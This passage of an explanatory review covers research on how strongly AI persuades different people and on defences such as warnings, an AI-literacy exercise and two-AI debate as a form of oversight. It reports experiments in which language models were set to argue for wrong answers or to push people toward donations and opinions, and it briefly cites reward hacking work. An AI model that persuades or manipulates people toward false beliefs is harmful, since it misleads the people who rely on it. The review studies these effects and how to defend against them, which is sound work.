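The table collects the main findings on how much AI persuades different people, including two from Costello and colleagues' experiments with conspiracy theories. The findings are measured in different units, so they can't be ranked by size.

| Trait | Study and people | People with more of the trait | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Tamura and colleagues, 130 Japanese adults, footbridge dilemma | Changed less | Odds × 0.94 per IQ point |
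| Intelligence | The same people, switch dilemma | No clear difference | Odds × 0.99 per IQ point |
| Need for cognition | Jones and colleagues, American students | Changed less | 3.9 points per standard deviation |
| Need for cognition | Carrillo and colleagues, 770 Italian adults | Said they changed more | – |
| Self-rated expertise | Jones and colleagues, American students | No clear difference | – |
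| Political interest | Aldahoul and colleagues, 1,523 American adults, AI arguing for a side | No clear difference | Odds ratio × 0.76 per standard deviation |
| Education | Costello and colleagues, American adults | Changed slightly less | 1.6 points |
| Trust in AI | Costello and colleagues, American adults | Changed more | 5.4 points per standard deviation |
| Trust in AI | Aldahoul and colleagues, 1,523 American adults | No clear difference | – |

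The only rows based on an intelligence test come from one small study of unusual moral questions. The result for education is in the same direction as that study's footbridge result, but it is small and only just significant, and education is a poor measure of ability. The results for need for cognition are inconsistent, and that trait is only weakly related to intelligence.

Trust in AI has no consistent effect either. People who trusted AI more were persuaded more when an AI argued about conspiracy theories, but not when one argued about trolley problems or taxes. This could be because people discussing a conspiracy theory have to decide whether to believe the AI's facts, while people considering a moral dilemma mostly have to judge its reasons. The difference could also be due to the small size of the trolley study.

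None of these rows compares AI with human persuaders. They would all belong in the AI column of the worked example near the beginning, so even a large and certain effect of intelligence wouldn't show that AI has a special advantage with less able people. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that the footbridge result might have been the same if a person had written the argument.

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment had both kinds of adviser but left out the need for cognition questionnaire, so it couldn't be used to make the comparison for that trait. Hackenburg and colleagues tested audience traits with both AI and human persuaders, and AI's persuasive advantage was probably somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. This remains the closest evidence on the fourth link, but it concerns knowledge of a topic rather than intelligence.

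## What protects people from AI persuasion

People in Jones and colleagues' experiments became warier of a bad AI adviser once they saw the right answers, but people rarely see the right answers in real conversations. Researchers have therefore tested measures that don't require showing them, such as warning people beforehand or having a second AI argue the other side. Ideally, a measure would make false claims less persuasive and leave true ones as persuasive as before.

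### Warnings

Psychologists have tested warnings since the early 1960s, usually by telling people that someone is about to try to change their minds. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled 17 studies that compared warned and unwarned people who had received the same message. The warned people were less persuaded (d = 0.38, or about 9 or 10 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25). The message still had some effect on them, since in seven studies they ended up slightly closer to its position than people who got neither a warning nor a message (d = 0.21).

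Warnings seem to work by getting people to think of objections. In three studies where an unrelated task distracted people between the warning and the message, the warning had no detectable effect. In six studies that varied how directly the topic affected people, warnings had a large effect when people had something at stake (d = 0.92) and almost none when they didn't (d = 0.01).

If so, warnings may give less protection to people of lower cognitive ability, who may find it harder to come up with objections. But Wood and Quinn didn't analyse ability, and distraction is only a rough stand-in for it.

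People who are warned about a persuasive message may also come up with bad objections to it. Wood and Quinn describe the extra thinking that warnings prompt as biased, because people use it to defend what they already believe. They found no significant effect of argument strength on how well warnings worked. A warning that improved people's judgement should protect them more against weak arguments than strong ones, so the older warnings seem to have made people more suspicious in general.

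Warnings can temporarily backfire. In 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, people moved towards the position they expected to hear (d = 0.37). The shift was largest when they expected an expert (d = 0.71). Wood and Quinn think people agreed in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. When researchers cancelled the message, the shift disappeared.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short notice warning people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The AI argued against the person's starting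 position unless that position was near the middle of the scale.

People who read the warning changed their opinions 48% less than people who didn't, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, or about a quarter of the average 8-point change without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, which can explain the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to take the 48% figure too literally.

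Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference beyond the general notice. The notice also didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that it protected people specifically against political persuasion. But it may not have made them better judges of arguments, since someone can trust AI in general and still dismiss everything it says in one conversation, whether true or false. The experiments couldn't measure whether people ended up closer to the truth, because the political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides.

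Orchinik and Rand didn't report results by ability. If the notice reduces everyone's opinion change by the same percentage, it will help the most persuadable people most. In the second set of invented results near the beginning, halving the AI's effect would reduce opinion change by 7 points for less able readers and 4.5 points for more able readers. But if people have to think of objections for the notice to work, it could reduce opinion change by a smaller percentage for less able people.

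People read this notice just before the conversation, but anyone using AI to mislead people will leave it out, so their targets would have to remember a warning they saw somewhere else. Wood and Quinn included only studies in which the message was due within 15 minutes of the warning, so we can't learn from the older research how long a warning keeps working.

### Playing the part of a language model

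*Train Yourself as an LLM* describes a longer exercise called LLMimic, in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and pick whichever of two answers would earn the higher reward. The exercise takes about 15 minutes and includes examples of how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

In the experiment, 274 American adults either did the exercise or watched a video about the history of AI. An AI based on GPT-4o then tried to persuade them to donate to Save the Children, give money for no particular cause, or book a featured hotel. The money was imaginary. The table gives the share of people who complied.

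| | After the video | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 76% | 69% |
| Money for no cause | 32% | 26% |
| Featured hotel | 60% | 45% |
| All three | 59% | 48% |

The overall difference was barely significant after the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds, and a simple comparison of 59% with 48% falls slightly short of significance. None of the three scenarios showed a significant difference by itself.

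The exercise reduced the share of people who gave to charity by about as much as the share who paid for no cause, which looks like general suspicion. But the amounts paid suggest that people who did the exercise may have been better at telling a good request from a bad one. If we count people who paid nothing as paying $0, the average charity donation was about $50 after the exercise and $47 after the video, while the average payment for no cause was about $11 after the exercise and $20 after the video. Only 11 people in each group paid for no cause, so this could easily be chance.

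The researchers recorded education only to adjust for it, and didn't test whether the exercise helped less educated people more. More educated people were no harder to persuade. Practice at persuading others didn't seem to protect people either, since those who often sold or negotiated at work were more likely to give in.

It is also unclear why the exercise worked, if it did. People who did it rated their knowledge of AI more highly, but those with higher ratings were no better at resisting the AI.

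### What suspicion costs

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ran the experiment on economic misconceptions mentioned earlier. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, which was instructed not to make up evidence, then argued for the economists' view in a three-round conversation.

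Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added true details linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party, along with a photograph. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who read nothing beforehand and by 0.86 among those who read the strongest message, a 28% smaller drop. Of those who read nothing, 34% completely abandoned the misconception, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest message.

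A more general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's notice may have worked better because it mentioned that someone could be using the AI to persuade, though the topics and the AI's instructions also differed.

People who read the strongest message wrote more and argued back more, which suggests they weren't using political bias as a simple cue to dismiss the AI with little effort. This fits Wood and Quinn's account, in which warned people think harder to defend their existing views. Self-reported knowledge of the topic made little difference to how people responded to the message. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't report results by cognitive ability.

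By the economists' standards, the suspicion did harm here. For every 100 people who read the strongest message, about 12 more kept a misconception after the conversation than would have without the message. These people also trusted AI slightly less and were less willing to let it challenge their views again. Similar suspicion could make AI conversations less effective at reducing belief in conspiracy theories.

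Whether general suspicion does more good than harm depends on how often AI misleads people. Suppose someone has 100 conversations with an AI, each on a different topic, and each moves them 8 points. The AI argues for the truth in 90 of them and for something false in the other 10. The table gives the total movement in points.

| | Towards the truth | Away from it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 720 | 80 | 640 |
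| Suspicion that halves every effect | 360 | 40 | 320 |
| Discernment that halves only the misleading effects | 720 | 40 | 680 |

Here general suspicion halves what the person learns. Suspicion would do more good than harm if most of the conversations were misleading, or if being misled did much more harm than being informed did good. For example, if being misled did ten times as much harm as being informed did good, halving every effect would be worthwhile once more than one conversation in 11 was misleading. A warning is therefore easier to justify for an unexpected message asking for money than for questions about homework.

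### Opposing advocates

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The same arrangement might protect people from persuasion, because each AI has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Two AI debaters could read the story, and each argued for a different answer. For comparison, other judges heard a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly.

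| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and picking the most convincing one. This made AI judges less accurate when a single AI advised them, but more accurate when two AIs debated, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more. If that holds more widely, a very persuasive AI is less dangerous when an equally persuasive AI argues against it.

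The result depends on verified quotations, which arguments about a drug or a tariff seldom have. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text as verified. Without this, as Khan and colleagues point out, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

Debate also helps judges only if the debaters are skilled enough. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports an earlier experiment in which the judges likewise couldn't see the texts. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between humans and 74% after hearing a single human adviser. With AI debaters and advisers, they were right 78% and 80% of the time, so adding an opponent didn't help.

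*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI debate helps people judge claims they already have opinions about. Sixty-eight Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether statements about the disease were true. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% when two copies of GPT-4o debated a statement, and went from 61% to 60% when a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. The next table shows how often people changed their answers, grouped by their initial confidence.

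| | Two debaters | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer, low confidence | 12% | 41% |
| Gave up a right answer, moderate confidence | 20% | 36% |
| Gave up a right answer, high confidence | 13% | 27% |
| Corrected a wrong answer, low confidence | 62% | 54% |
| Corrected a wrong answer, moderate confidence | 50% | 47% |
| Corrected a wrong answer, high confidence | 33% | 42% |

With two debaters, people were much less likely to give up a right answer, but how often they corrected a wrong one did not differ significantly. General suspicion would have reduced both kinds of change, so this is good evidence that debate improved people's discernment, and the clearest such evidence for any of these measures.

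A newer experiment with a stronger model had a similar but less certain result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but stayed roughly the same after advice from a single adviser (51% before and 49% after). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be a return towards chance. With about 100 people per experiment, the difference between 58% and 49% could also be luck.

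### Debate and weaker judges

None of these studies broke down its results by participants' intelligence. Khan and colleagues trained 30 human judges and kept the 21 who performed best by the study's criteria. The closest evidence about less able people comes from judges who were unsure of their answers and from weaker AI models acting as judges.

People who are unsure seem to benefit most from debate. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who started with low confidence were right 77% of the time after a debate and 56% of the time after hearing from a single adviser. The gap was smaller among more confident people. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident people gained more from debate. But low confidence is different from low ability, because people who know little about a topic don't always realise it.

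In Khan and colleagues' study, AI judges were less accurate than human judges, but debate raised the accuracy of both by 28 percentage points compared with no help. A single adviser raised it by 18 points for the humans and only 6 for the AI judges, so the weaker judges gained more from hearing a second side. More capable AI judges were still more accurate than less capable ones, however strong the debaters were. Debate may therefore help less able people a great deal but still leave them less accurate than more able people.

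Later studies with AI judges had mixed results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that debate beat a single adviser, but that its advantage over the judge answering alone depended on the task. In one of Carro and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a deliberately weakened judge gained more from an extra round of rebuttal than a standard judge did.

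*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, one AI proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second AI criticised it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. Discernment again improved, as the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before.

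In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked much less when a critic was involved, and treated its objections as evidence. Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five combinations.

Someone who asks a second chatbot about the first one's claims could make the same mistake by treating its reply as another expert's word. They would then have the problem of Goldman's novice, who faces two apparent experts who disagree. The second chatbot helps more if it points to something the person can check, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a source that doesn't contain the quoted figure. People with lower cognitive ability may be able to check fewer of these things, but checking a specific objection is usually easier than finding it.

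Elasky and colleagues found that one independent criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. If this is also true of people and everyday topics, someone could get much of the protection by asking a different AI what is wrong with an argument. But they would have to think of asking, and people whom an AI has fully convinced have the least reason to ask.
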